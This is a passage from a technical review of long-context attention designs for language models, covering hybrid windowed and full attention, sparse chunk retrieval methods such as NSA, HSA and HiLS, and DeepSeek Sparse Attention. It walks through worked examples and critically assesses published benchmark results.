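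*InfiX-V1* reports a similar replacement in a much larger test model, which has 16 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Of its 27 layers, 18 received a window of 512 tokens. After 80 billion training tokens, the average over seven benchmarks had fallen from 30.3 with full attention to 29.1. The developers then enlarged the windowed layers and trained each version on 90 billion tokens, with eleven benchmarks:

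| Design | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full attention in all layers, 4 KV heads of 128 dimensions | 35.6 |
| Windowed layers with 8 KV heads | 34.5 |
| Windowed layers with 8 KV heads of 192 dimensions | 36.5 |
| As above, with 192 dimensions in the full layers too | 36.2 |
| Windowed layers with 24 query heads instead of 16, and a gate | 34.8 |

The developers conclude that extra KV heads bring the hybrid close to full attention and that wider heads make it better than full attention. The results support the second claim better than the first. With extra KV heads, the hybrid was still 1.1 points behind, about the same gap as the unmodified hybrid had in the earlier comparison. But the full-attention model did not get wider heads, so the hybrid that beat it also had more parameters in its attention layers.

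Enlarging windowed layers adds little memory. In the finished InfiX-V1 model, a windowed layer stores 2.5 times as many numbers per token as a full layer. But at 131,072 tokens and 16 bits per number, the 30 windowed layers need only 75 MiB of cache, compared with 3 GiB for the 12 full layers.

The benchmarks in this ablation cover knowledge, reading, mathematics and programming, mostly with short prompts. The results show that a hybrid can keep general ability, but they provide very little evidence about recall from beyond the window.

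### Letting each token choose

In a standard hybrid, every token passes through the same full layers, including tokens that are easy to predict from the previous word. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LoGo*, let each token choose. Every layer computes windowed attention over 128 tokens, and a small gate decides whether to compute full attention as well. For a token with stream x, the rule is

```
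p  =  sigmoid(w · x)

output  =  (1 − p) × windowed output  +  p × full output     if p > b
output  =  windowed output                                   otherwise
```

where w is learned and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The threshold b controls the cost. After each training batch, the program raises b slightly if more than the target share of tokens used full attention and lowers it if fewer did. At the start b is below zero, so all tokens use both branches until the gate has learned something useful.

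Pan and colleagues compared four models with 1.5 billion parameters. One gives full attention to half of its layers, another to half of its heads and a third to half of its tokens, so these three need about the same amount of attention computation. All four models trained on 100 billion tokens in 8K-token texts, then on 10 billion in 32K-token texts and 10 billion in 128K-token texts. The table gives average scores on RULER's needle tasks, with the first two columns measured after the 32K stage and the last two after the 128K stage.

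| Full attention in | 16K | 32K | 32K, final model | 64K, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 81.9 | 64.9 | 73.3 | 42.8 |
| Half of the layers | 83.9 | 66.5 | 72.1 | 44.9 |
| Half of the heads | 79.5 | 57.2 | 61.3 | 34.0 |
| Half of the tokens (LoGo) | 85.2 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 52.5 |

The ordinary hybrid again matched full attention. LoGo did better than both, and its lead grew with length. Splitting by heads did worst on long texts, which fits the earlier finding in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* that mixing within a layer makes long-range ability develop more slowly.

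The gate seems to assign full attention sensibly. It used full attention in many layers for tokens that repeat a distant passage and for many sentence beginnings, but mostly not for the later words of fixed phrases.

LoGo reduces arithmetic but not the size of the cache, because any later token may need to attend to the whole text. With half of the tokens selected, its program ran about twice as fast at 64K as a full-attention program written with the same tools, but slower than the best available full-attention program. When a server decodes several texts together, the current version skips full attention only if none of them needs it. Replacing only the full-attention layers of an ordinary hybrid with LoGo layers keeps the hybrid's memory saving and adds some of LoGo's saving in arithmetic. In Pan and colleagues' test, this also improved recall.

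### Dividing the text among heads

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CoWindow Attention*, give every layer access to the whole text but no single head. All heads read the first few tokens and the most recent ones. The program divides the stretch in between into equal parts, one for each KV head. If the shared parts hold s tokens and the layer has H KV heads, the last token reads

```
s + (N − s)/H
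```

tokens per head. In the recall experiment below, H is 8 and the published token budgets imply that s is 1,024. At 8,192 tokens, each head then reads 1,024 + 896 = 1,920 tokens, less than a quarter of the text.

The model had to memorise 256 random key-value pairs and return the value for a given key. Shi and colleagues tested whether coverage mattered, or only the number of tokens per head, by keeping the window width constant and making several heads read the same part of the text. The second column shows the share of an 8K text that at least one head can read, calculated from the formula.

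| Different distant parts among 8 heads | Readable share, 8K | Recall, 8K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 34% | 32.9% |
| 4 | 56% | 52.3% |
| 8 (CoWindow) | 100% | 89.73% |
| Full attention in every head | 100% | 89.97% |

The model recalled nearly every pair that at least one head could attend to and few others, as the small effective reach of stacked windows would suggest. Recall was almost the same whether one head or all eight could attend to a pair.

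This task is artificial, but larger models gave similar results. At 14 billion parameters, CoWindow scored 89.1 on RULER at 32K and full attention scored 89.4. With both models extended to 128K without further training, CoWindow scored 66.6 and full attention 65.8. At 32 billion parameters, after a separate round of continued training, the two designs scored within 0.3 points of each other at both lengths.

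The method reduces computation by at most a factor of H, so attention computation still grows with the square of the text's length. At 128K tokens on eight processors, the attention step ran 7.4 times as fast in a forward pass and 3 times as fast in decoding. The current program keeps the full cache. As the text grows, a fact gets further from the current token and moves from one head's part of the text to the next, so most heads have to store keys and values long before they read them.

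CoWindow's good result is surprising given how poorly half-and-half heads performed in Pan and colleagues' comparison. Half of the heads in that design never attend to distant text, whereas every head in CoWindow does. Nobody has yet compared the two designs at the same model size and on the same data.

### How a hybrid looks something up

Full layers matter most for recall, but Kale and colleagues studied what the other layers do, in hybrids with recurrent layers. They used questions that need two lookups. A prompt might contain 17 facts, including that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the office, and ask where the ball is. The model has to find "Alice" first and then use that name to find the place.

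To test what the model had computed by each layer, the researchers copied the last token's residual stream into the same layer of a second prompt, in which Alice is in the garden. If the stream already held the first prompt's answer, the model should favour "office". If it held only the name, the model should look Alice up among the new facts and favour "garden". If it held only a position in the list, the model should favour a third place, which the second prompt put in the row where the first had Alice's location. The layer-by-layer measurements used arbitrary keys and numbers instead of names and rooms.

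In Nemotron-H, streams copied just before layer 40, its last attention layer, favoured the answer "garden", while those copied just after it favoured "office". Layer 40 had turned the name into an answer, mostly through a few of its heads. Attention layers accounted for 95% of the total shift towards the answer, although they are only a seventh of the layers that move information between tokens.

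The recurrent layers also help by carrying the name to the attention layer that uses it. Replacing the outputs of selected recurrent layers with outputs from a prompt about Bob switched part of the lookup from Alice's place to Bob's in all four hybrids tested. In four of seven hybrids, recurrent layers after the last attention layer could also look up a fact in their own memory, but the effect was modest. Writing a different fact into that memory multiplied the odds of the matching answer by 1.3 to 2.7.

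If each lookup in a chain needs its own attention layer, a hybrid with very few of them could fail at tasks such as variable tracking, even when every fact is readable. The prompts in this study were short and required only two lookups, so they do not show whether this happens.

### How fine-tuning can damage recall

A hybrid's recall depends on a few layers, so it may be easy to disturb. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, fine-tuned four hybrids of full and linear attention on worked solutions to mathematics problems, a common way to teach step-by-step reasoning. The hybrids' developers had made them by converting full-attention models. The models' mathematics scores rose, but many recall scores fell on the two harder of RULER's three single-needle tasks. The last column shows the effect of a repair in which the researchers restored the full-attention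 layers' original query and key matrices and kept everything else from the fine-tuned model.

| Model, task and length | Before | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypeNet-2B, needle task 2, 128K | 88.0 | 48.4 | 83.2 |
| HypeNet-5B, needle task 3, 256K | 75.2 | 65.4 | 76.4 |
| HypeNet-9B, needle task 2, 256K | 67.2 | 9.4 | 19.6 |
| HypeNet-9B, needle task 3, 256K | 52.0 | 22.8 | 42.6 |
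| Jet-Nemotron-2B, needle task 2, 64K | 91.0 | 28.4 | 34.0 |

The proposed cause resembles Large-Window Laziness. Each step of a worked solution depends mostly on the steps just before it, so training adjusts the queries and keys to find nearby tokens. The researchers measured the training signal on attention scores, which fell roughly exponentially with distance. In the most affected layer of HypeNet-5B, 25 of 32 heads attended to nearer tokens on average after fine-tuning. The values, which determine what a head copies, still receive a useful signal at every position. Restoring the old value matrices instead did not bring back recall, which is consistent with this explanation.

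Restoring the original query and key matrices after fine-tuning kept most of the improvement in mathematics. HypeNet-9B's average on a set of 500 problems rose from 17.6% to 39.8% with fine-tuning, then fell to 37.6% after the repair. Keeping the matrices fixed during fine-tuning also protected recall, but less well than restoring them afterwards.

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions without worked reasoning mostly preserved recall, and it raised HypeNet-9B's score on the third needle task at 256K from 52.0 to 86.8. Reasoning data sometimes helped too. After fine-tuning on a different collection, OpenThoughts-3, HypeNet-5B's score on that task rose from 75.2 to 91.4, according to the published table. The repair then lowered it to 79.4, although the paper's text describes the change as a recovery. Zhou and colleagues' tables include no fine-tuned full-attention model for comparison, so it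 is unclear how much of the damage is specific to hybrids.

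## How does a model learn to fetch distant chunks?

Retrieval keeps the whole text available, but each token attends only to the distant chunks that score highest against its query. The hard part is training the model to score the useful chunks highest.

### One retrieval step

Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right*, presented a method called HiLS in July. Its basic procedure is common to most designs of this kind:

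1. The program divides the earlier text into chunks of S consecutive tokens.
2. For each chunk it computes a chunk summary key, a vector of the same length as an ordinary key.
3. The current token's query scores the summary key of every chunk that lies before the window.
4. The program keeps the K chunks with the highest scores and ignores the rest.
5. The token attends to the individual tokens in those K chunks and in its window.

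HiLS keeps 32 chunks of 64 tokens each and has a window of 512 tokens. Each token therefore reads about 2,560 tokens directly, or 2% of a 131,072-token text.

In the following example, the text has ten tokens. The first eight form two chunks of four, and the last two are the window. K is 1, and the query is (2, 0). Each chunk's summary key is the plain average of its keys, and the scores are not divided by √d.

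| Part of the text | Keys | Token scores | Sum of exp(score) | Mean key | Score of mean key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk A | (3, 0) and three times (0, 1) | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 406.4 | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.5 |
| Chunk B | four times (1, 0) | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 29.6 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Window | twice (0.5, 0) | 1, 1 | 5.4 | | |

Under full attention, the first token of chunk A would get 91% of the weight. But the mean key of chunk B scores higher than that of chunk A, so the program fetches B. The four tokens of B then share 84% of the weight and the window gets the rest, leaving none for the first token of A.

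### Why an average misses the needle

The sum of exp(score) over a chunk is its attention mass, which determines how much weight the chunk gets under full attention. An ideal summary key would therefore produce the logarithm of that sum:

```
ideal chunk score  =  log( exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + ... + exp(s_S) )
```

The log-sum-exp of the token scores is 6.0 for chunk A and 3.4 for chunk B, so A ranks higher under the ideal score. Hu and colleagues point out that this function is close to the highest token score when one token dominates the chunk, and close to the mean score plus log S when all tokens score about the same.

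The score of a mean key equals the mean of the token scores, so it ranks chunks well only when the scores within each chunk are nearly equal. Using the highest token score instead causes the opposite error, because it overrates chunks in which one token scores far above the rest. For example, a chunk of 64 tokens that each score 3 has a log mass of 7.2, while a chunk with one token at 6 and 63 at 0 has a log mass of 6.1, but ranking by the highest score puts the second chunk first.

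Larger chunks make the averaging problem worse. *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention* (2025) gives the score of a mean key as the relevant token's score divided by the chunk size, plus a contribution from the chunk's other tokens. Suppose 131,072 tokens are divided into 2,048 chunks of 64, and ordinary scores vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A single token with a score of 12 would get about 43% of the weight under full attention. But it raises its chunk's mean by only 12/64, or 0.19, while the chunk means vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.125. Its chunk would be among the 32 highest-scoring chunks only about a quarter of the time.

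Some methods keep a single strong key visible without any training. *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention* (2026) describes an earlier one, Quest, which stores the smallest and largest value of each key entry in a chunk and uses them to compute an upper limit on any token's score. In the example, the limit is 6 for chunk A and 2 for chunk B, so the program would fetch the right chunk. But the limit can be too high, because it can combine entries from different tokens. For the query (2, 2), it is 8 for chunk A, although no token in the chunk scores above 6.

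### Why ordinary training does not correct the choice

A model learns through small adjustments to its parameters. For each parameter, the training program computes a gradient, which measures how the prediction error would change if that parameter changed slightly. The program then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the error.

In the example, if chunk A's score rises from 1.5 to 1.6, the program still fetches B, so the output and the error stay the same. The gradient for A's score is therefore zero, even though fetching A would have been much better. More generally, *SAS* (2026) states that the selected chunks stay the same over whole ranges of scores, so the error on the next token provides no useful signal for the part of the model that selects them.

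The token keys change during training because the model also uses them for ordinary attention within the chunks it fetches. But this training doesn't directly optimize their average to be informative.

One solution is to train an indexer, a small module that ranks earlier tokens or chunks, with its own loss. According to *HyScale* (2026), current learned indexers use a separate loss that moves their scores closer to the main attention's weights. The designs below instead try to make the chunk scores part of the calculation that predicts the next token.

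### Landmark tokens

Mohtashami and Jaggi did this in 2023 by inserting a special landmark token after every 50 ordinary tokens. Its key serves as the chunk summary key. To compute attention, they split the softmax into two levels:

```
weight of token j in chunk c   =   (share of token j within chunk c)
                                 × (share of chunk c's landmark among
                                    the other landmarks and the local tokens)
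```

The landmark's share of attention multiplies the weight of every token in its chunk, so changing the landmark's score always changes the output. If a chunk helps predict the next token, training raises its landmark's score. Attention is also divided between the chunks and the local tokens, so the model has to learn when attending to distant chunks is useful.

During training, however, the model reads every chunk. It selects the best K only at test time. Training therefore takes as much compute as full attention. Mohtashami and Jaggi kept this manageable by training on texts of only 512 tokens.

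They first trained small models on books and measured their perplexity, a form of prediction error. An ordinary model reached 16.12 when reading 512 tokens and 16.76 when limited to 360. The landmark model reached 16.23 with 360 tokens, made up of 250 local tokens, ten landmarks and two fetched chunks. Choosing the tokens well therefore removed most of the increase in perplexity caused by the shorter input.

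They also fine-tuned LLaMA 7B for 15,000 steps on 512-token texts. With four fetched chunks, it found the passkey with high accuracy in prompts of up to 32K tokens, far beyond the original model's limit. To keep distances within the range used in training, the program assigned fetched chunks to positions just before the local text. The drawback is that chunks from far back are all treated as equally distant when the model chooses among them.

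The method does not extrapolate indefinitely. Leng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models*, trained a version on texts of 756 tokens. This model found a single needle 83% of the time at both 4K and 32K tokens, but never at 128K.

### Native Sparse Attention

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, made the selection part of training as well, so that the model never has to compute full attention. Their design, known as NSA, computes three separate attention outputs and adds them with learned weights between 0 and 1:

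- **Compressed.** A small trained network turns each block of 32 tokens into one key and one value. A new block starts every 16 tokens, so neighbouring blocks overlap.
- **Selected.** The model reads the original tokens in 16 chunks of 64 tokens, which always include the first chunk and the two most recent ones.
- **Window.** The model reads the last 512 tokens.

NSA chooses chunks by reusing the attention weights from the compressed branch. The compression network gets a gradient because its keys and values contribute directly to the output. But that gradient trains each key to draw attention to its own compressed value, not to lead the model to the right original tokens. If a compressed value can't hold the five digits of a passkey, attending to it may do little to improve the prediction, so its key may get little training signal about when to fetch that chunk.

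Yuan and colleagues chose this design after trying two others on a three-billion-parameter model. One trained the selector with a separate loss, and the other used Quest's limits without training a selector. Both had higher prediction error than NSA. The team then trained an NSA model that uses three billion of its 27 billion parameters per token, first on texts of 8K tokens and later 32K. It found every needle in texts of 64K tokens. On LongBench it averaged 46.9%, compared with 43.7% for a full-attention model trained the same way.

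Smaller versions trained by other researchers did much worse:

| Who tested NSA | Parameters | Single needle at the training length | Single needle at a longer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Every Token Counts* | 370 million | 97% at 4K | 60% at 64K |
| Hu and colleagues (HiLS) | 345 million | 49% at 8K | 5% at 32K |
| Leng and colleagues | 240 million | 23% at 4K | 0% at 32K |

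The teams behind these three papers overlap, and each was proposing or studying an alternative. Scores at the training length range from 23% to 97%, which suggests that implementation details matter a great deal. Leng and colleagues and the HiLS paper both describe NSA's summaries as mean-pooled, but Yuan and colleagues used a trained network to produce them. If the reimplementations really used averages, their low scores are better evidence about averaging than about NSA.

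### Weighting each chunk by its retrieval score

Hierarchical Sparse Attention (HSA), introduced by Hu, Leng and colleagues in *Random Long-Context Access for Mamba via Hardware-aligned Hierarchical Sparse Attention* (2025), uses the two-level structure of landmark attention but keeps only the best chunks during training as well as at inference. HSA selects chunks separately for every token, whereas its forerunner, described in *Efficient Length-Generalizable Attention via Causal Retrieval for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2024), fetched text once for each chunk.

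The token attends to each selected chunk separately, which gives K outputs. The layer then adds them up, weighted by their retrieval scores:

```
output  =  w_1 × (output from chunk 1)  +  ...  +  w_K × (output from chunk K)
```

The original version sets the weights by stick-breaking. The nearest selected chunk gets a share of the weight that depends on its score, the next one gets a share of what is left, and so on. If the nearer of two chunks scores 0 and the farther scores 2, the nearer one gets 50%, the farther one gets 88% of the remaining half, or 44%, and 6% goes unused. This favours recent text without any position encoding. Later versions use an ordinary softmax over the selected scores.

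Either way, training now raises the scores of selected chunks that help the prediction and lowers the scores of those that don't. Chunks that the program did not select still get no gradient. This matters less in short training texts. A text of 8,192 tokens has only 128 chunks of 64 tokens, so a model that selects 32 chunks includes at least a quarter of them, and a useful chunk has a fair chance of being selected even before the scores are accurate.

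The first HSA model, RAMba, combined this layer with the recurrent model Mamba. After training on texts of 4K tokens, it found every passkey in texts of up to 64 million tokens. But the filler in these tests repeats the same few sentences, so the chunk with the passkey is easy to tell apart from the others.

Leng and colleagues used harder tasks to test which parts of the design mattered. They trained 240-million-parameter models on 4K texts, fine-tuned them on RULER-style tasks, and averaged their scores on a single needle, two needles among six, and variable tracking. Some versions had a small encoder that read each whole chunk in both directions before the model summarised it. Some of these encoders also had an extra token whose output became the summary key. A third change, the bypass, sent the retrieved information through the feed-forward part of the layer instead of adding it directly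 to the residual stream.

| Version | 4K | 128K | 32 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged summaries, no additions | 60.9 | 40.1 | 21.0 |
| Bypass only | 78.1 | 73.0 | 39.0 |
| Encoder only | 78.1 | 75.6 | 60.3 |
| Encoder and summary token | 84.1 | 82.2 | 56.2 |
| Encoder, summary token and bypass | 87.9 | 85.7 | 79.8 |

At 8 million tokens, most versions had the needle's chunk among the eight they selected, but they answered correctly far less often when it ranked low among the eight. The weighting that makes the scores trainable also causes this drop, because a chunk with a weight of 0.1 contributes only a tenth of its output.

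The number of chunks selected for each token also affected the scores. A model trained with 64 chunks, enough to cover its whole 4K training text, scored 93.9 at 4K, compared with 87.9 for one trained with eight. At 32 million tokens, the 64-chunk model scored lower, at 69.7 compared with 79.8. Selecting only a few chunks during training forces the model to discriminate between them, which matters more as the text grows. The scores at 32 million tokens are less certain than those at 4K because they appear to rest on fewer than 100 trials per task.

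### HSA-UltraLong and the warm-up

Hu and colleagues scaled the method up in *Every Token Counts*. Their largest model, HSA-UltraLong, has eight billion parameters, about one billion of them active for each token, and was trained on eight trillion tokens. Every layer has windowed attention, and some layers in the upper half also have HSA. The windowed attention uses RoPE, while the retrieval uses no position encoding. A similar split improved needle scores in hybrids with full-attention layers. The longest training texts had 32K tokens, but the model found single needles almost perfectly in texts of up to 16 million tokens, 500 times as long.

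A 512-token window often hurt ordinary tasks, so a 4K window was desirable. But models trained from scratch with the 4K window failed to generalise beyond 4K tokens, probably because of Large-Window Laziness, this time in retrieval layers instead of full-attention layers.

The researchers fixed this problem with a warm-up, in which the model had a window of 512 tokens and fetched enough chunks to cover the entire 16K training text, so every chunk received a gradient. Once the model could find needles well beyond the window, they enlarged the window to 4K and reduced the number of fetched chunks.

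They compared this with another warm-up in which the model kept its 4K window but had to reproduce a text it had just read. The test models had about half a billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, in texts of 16K tokens. The table gives accuracy on a RULER task with several needles.

| Model | 4K | 8K | 64K | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 89 | 23 | 5 | 0 |
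| HSA, copying warm-up | 100 | 96 | 93 | 93 |
| HSA, short-window warm-up | 99 | 95 | 90 | 66 |

Copying produced the best recall at a million tokens but slightly worse prediction on books at 4K tokens. Its perplexity on the books was 18.87, compared with 18.61 for full attention and 18.30 for the short-window warm-up. Hu and colleagues used the short window for the large model.

The full-attention model is a weak baseline. It scored 23% at 8K, half the length of its training texts, so extrapolation can't explain the low score. The 345-million-parameter full-attention model in the HiLS experiments scored 97% on a similar task at its training length of 8K. The table therefore supports the claim that HSA extrapolates, but not that it recalls better than well-trained full attention at ordinary lengths.

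The models had also seen the needle format in training. In the small-scale tests and in the warm-up, the researchers turned 1% of the training samples into RULER-style tasks by inserting a needle and adding a question and answer at the end, so that the models would understand the question. The test texts were still far longer than any in training, but the scores may overstate how well the model would find a fact that nobody had marked as a needle.

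Three other observations suggest that the retrieval ability is fragile. Before training on 32K-token texts, the model's needle accuracy fell steadily with length because the earlier training texts, though 16K tokens long, mostly contained few real long-range connections. In continued training, a 512-token window gave better extrapolation than a 4K window. Fine-tuning on short conversations could reduce the model's long-range recall again.

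On 14 general benchmarks, the large model averaged 57.3, versus 56.6 for a full-attention model of the same size trained on the same amount of data. Most of the benchmark prompts fit in the 4K window, so the result mainly shows that adding retrieval did no harm.

### HiLS: approximating the attention mass

HSA learns its summary keys, but its design does not tie a chunk's score to the attention mass that full attention would give the chunk. HiLS approximates the log-sum-exp formula with a linear function, which it can compute with a single summary key.

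Each chunk again ends with a landmark token, but HiLS uses the landmark's query, u, instead of its key. This vector stands in for the later queries that might need something from the chunk. Leaving out the division by √d, the method computes

```
p_j            =  exp(u · k_j) / (sum of exp(u · k_m) over the chunk)
summary key    =  k'  =  sum of p_j k_j
entropy bias   =  b   =  − sum of p_j log p_j
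chunk score    =  q · k' + b
```

The summary key is thus the result of the landmark attending to its own chunk. To see where the formula comes from, let f(q) be the ideal score, the logarithm of the sum of exp(q · k_j). A first-order Taylor expansion approximates f near u by its tangent:

```
f(q)  ≈  f(u) + k' · (q − u)  =  q · k' + [ f(u) − u · k' ]
```

The slope of f at u is k'. Since log p_j = u · k_j − f(u), averaging over the chunk with weights p_j shows that the bracketed term is b. This entropy bias is log S when the landmark spreads its attention evenly and close to zero when it concentrates on one token, so it covers both extremes of the log-sum-exp.

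Suppose both landmarks in the earlier example have the query (1, 0). For chunk A, the weights p are 0.87 for the first token and 0.04 for each of the others. The summary key is (2.61, 0.13), the bias is 0.53, and the chunk scores 5.75, close to the exact 6.01. Chunk B's score of 2 + 1.39 = 3.39 is exact. Chunk A scores higher, so the program now fetches it.

A tangent to this function never lies above it, so HiLS can underestimate a chunk but not overestimate it. The model adjusts the query before scoring, so this guarantee holds only for the adjusted query. The underestimate can be large if the landmark was built for a different kind of query. With u = (0, 1), chunk A would score 1.98 and rank below chunk B. A chunk with several unrelated facts is therefore harder to score, because one landmark query has to represent all the questions that might come later.

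HiLS computes each token's final weight by multiplying the token's share within its chunk by the chunk's share of the total mass, with each chunk's mass approximated as exp(chunk score). In the example with u = (1, 0), chunk A gets 98% of the weight and the window gets 2%. Because the approximate mass affects the output, the next-token error trains the landmarks directly.

### What the small HiLS models recalled

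Hu and colleagues trained models with 345 million parameters on about 30 billion tokens, using 8K-token texts, and turned 5% of the samples into RULER-style tasks. All the sparse models could fetch about 2,000 tokens. The "exact mass" model computes the true attention mass of every chunk and keeps the chunks with the most. This removes any estimation error but saves no scoring work.

| Model | One needle, 8K | One needle, 128K | Two of six needles, 8K | Two of six needles, 128K | Variable tracking, 8K | Variable tracking, 128K |
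|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| Exact mass | 100 | 46 | 97 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| HSA-UltraLong design | 87 | 80 | 79 | 60 | 23 | 21 |
| HiLS | 100 | 99 | 95 | 95 | 72 | 61 |

At 4 million tokens, 512 times the training length, HiLS still scored 96, 89 and 43 on the three tasks. Its perplexity at 8K was 4.94, practically the same as full attention's 4.96.

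HiLS did much better than the exact masses it was designed to approximate. The researchers suggest that irrelevant tokens each contribute a little to a chunk's true mass, that these contributions add up in a long text, and that compressing a chunk into one key cancels some of this noise. They did not test this explanation separately.

HiLS's lead over full attention in variable tracking at 8K may be temporary. With 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 300 billion tokens, full attention scored 94% and HiLS 91%. HiLS kept its advantage beyond the training length. At 512K tokens, it scored 92%, 99% and 60% on the three tasks, while full attention scored zero.

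To see what produced the gains, the researchers changed one or two parts of the 345-million-parameter model at a time. The derivation above leaves out two of these parts. One is a small learned correction to the query, used only for scoring chunks. The other is a position encoding called HoPE, which keeps the RoPE rotations that complete a full turn within the training length and removes the slower ones. The scores are for the task with two of six needles.

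| Version of HiLS | 8K | 128K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95 | 95 | 91 |
| Landmark's own key as summary key | 93 | 91 | 83 |
| Mean key as summary key | 68 | 3 | 2 |
| No query correction | 77 | 33 | 1 |
| Landmark's own key, no query correction | 79 | 9 | 1 |
| RoPE instead of HoPE | 81 | 0 | 0 |

The mean key did badly even though its score helped determine the output, so training the score by gradient cannot make up for a summary that hides the needle. The Taylor approximation contributed less than the paper's emphasis suggests. Replacing it with the landmark's own key lowered results by only 4 points at 128K, while removing the query correction lowered them by 62 and restoring RoPE lowered them by 95. Hu and colleagues say they do not yet fully understand why the query correction helps so much.

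### Converting a 7B model

Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has three windowed layers for each full-attention layer. Hu and colleagues replaced the full-attention layers with HiLS, cut the windows from 4,096 tokens to 512, and trained the resulting model on 50 billion more tokens in 8K-token texts. For comparison, they gave the original design the same shorter windows and additional training. RULER-style examples made up 5% of the training data in both runs.

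The RULER column headings in the table are text lengths, and the scores cover three task types. The general average covers eleven benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

| Version of Olmo 3 7B | RULER, 8K | RULER, 16K | RULER, 128K | General average | LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no further training | 11.3 | 3.7 | 0 | 43.88 | 29.0 |
| Full-attention layers, further training | 99.7 | 33.0 | 0 | 43.24 | 28.0 |
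| HiLS with HoPE | 99.0 | 98.7 | 94.7 | 43.35 | 33.2 |
| HiLS with RoPE | 98.7 | 50.7 | 1.0 | 41.68 | 30.0 |

The original model scored 11.3% at 8K, and 99.7% after further training that included the synthetic examples. Its full-attention layers could already attend to the whole text before that training, so most of the increase probably came from learning the question format from those examples.

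The conversion preserved general ability on average, though scores on individual tests changed. Compared with the full-attention version given the same further training, HiLS lost 2.5 points on MMLU and 4.3 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but gained about 3 points each on science questions and on two sets of mathematics problems. Another conversion required much less training, updating only the landmarks and the query correction on 5 billion tokens. It also kept the general scores but reached only 22.3% on RULER at 8K.

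LongBench is a better test of practical use because its documents and questions are not synthetic needles. HiLS led the full-attention version there by 5.2 points, but extending that version to 32K with YaRN, which rescales RoPE for longer texts, cut the lead to 1.5. Some of the advantage therefore came from better handling of unfamiliar distances. The 7B comparison also has no full-attention version with HoPE, and none trained on long texts, the usual way to extend a model's context length.

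### Does the selection need a gradient?

The HSA and HiLS papers argue that models select chunks accurately only if the next-token error trains the retrieval scores. *Every Token Counts* calls three things essential for extrapolation: attending to each chunk separately, weighting chunks by their retrieval scores, and using no position encoding in the retrieval part.

More recent designs omit some of these. *FreeSolo* (October 2026) selects chunks using fixed summaries computed from the average and length of their keys. No gradient passes through the selection, and a single softmax covers all the selected tokens, yet the model extrapolates to longer texts after training only on short ones. Like HSA-UltraLong, it uses RoPE for local text and no position encoding for retrieval. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes a single softmax over selected and local tokens,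 with chunk scores used only for selection.

*Recursive Sparse Attention* (November 2026) trains its chunk scores on a separate target, the total weight that full attention gives each group of tokens. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues found a similar target inferior, but they averaged the attention weights within each chunk and measured prediction error instead of recall.

These results make it less likely that a gradient through the scores is necessary. The evidence that position handling matters is more consistent. In both the small and the 7B HiLS models, replacing HoPE with RoPE nearly eliminated recall at 128K, even though the retrieval method stayed the same and the gradient still reached the scores.

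## How cheap is the search itself?

Retrieval limits how many distant tokens each token attends to, but the program first has to find those distant tokens. In the designs described so far, it scores the summary key of every earlier chunk for each new token, so the search takes longer as the text grows.

### Reading and scoring

Each token reads its window and K chunks of S tokens, or W + KS tokens in total. The last token also scores about N/S summary keys, and the average token half as many. For a whole text, one attention head therefore computes about

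```
reading    N(W + KS)   scores
search     N²/(2S)     scores
```

Mistral's head dimension is 128, so each score takes 128 multiplications, whether the key represents a token or a chunk. With S = 64, K = 64 and W = 4,096, each token attends to 8,192 tokens.

| Scores per head | N = 131,072 | N = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1.07 billion | 8.59 billion |
| Search | 0.13 billion | 8.59 billion |
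| Retrieval in total | 1.21 billion | 17.2 billion |
| Full attention | 8.59 billion | 550 billion |

At 131,072 tokens, the search adds only an eighth to the work of reading. The two take equal work at 1,048,576 tokens, and beyond that the search takes more. In decoding, they are equal at 524,288 tokens, because the newest token has to search all the chunks, while the average token in a full pass has only half of them before it. These counts leave out the values. Adding a token's value to the output takes another 128 multiplications, so both lengths double if all multiplications are counted.

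In this example, retrieval at a million tokens still takes only 1/32 as much compute as full attention. But it only divides the quadratic term by S, so once the search takes up most of the compute, doubling the text roughly quadruples the total again.

Larger chunks would shorten the search but lengthen the reading. The sum N/S + KS is smallest when S = √(N/K), which is 128 for a million tokens and K = 64. For the last token, that modestly lowers the total from 24,576 scores to 20,480, but larger chunks make it harder to detect a single relevant token from a summary key.

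Retrieval does not shrink the KV cache either, because any chunk may be needed later. With Mistral's dimensions, the cache takes 16 GiB at 131,072 tokens and 128 GiB at 1,048,576, and the summary keys add just under 1%. A server can move the cache to cheaper memory, but then it must fetch the selected parts for every new token.

### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

The most widely used design does without chunks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which an indexer scores every earlier token separately, and the main attention reads the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. In a text of 131,072 tokens, that is 1.6% of the total. DeepSeek calls the method DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA). The score of an earlier token s is

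```
index score of s   =   sum over indexer heads h of   w_h × max(0, q_h · k_s)
```

The indexer has its own queries q_h, one per head, and a single key k_s per token, shared by all its heads. Each head's weight w_h depends on the current token. If two heads have weights 1 and 0.5 and their dot products with a key are 3 and −2, the score is 3, because the negative product counts as zero.

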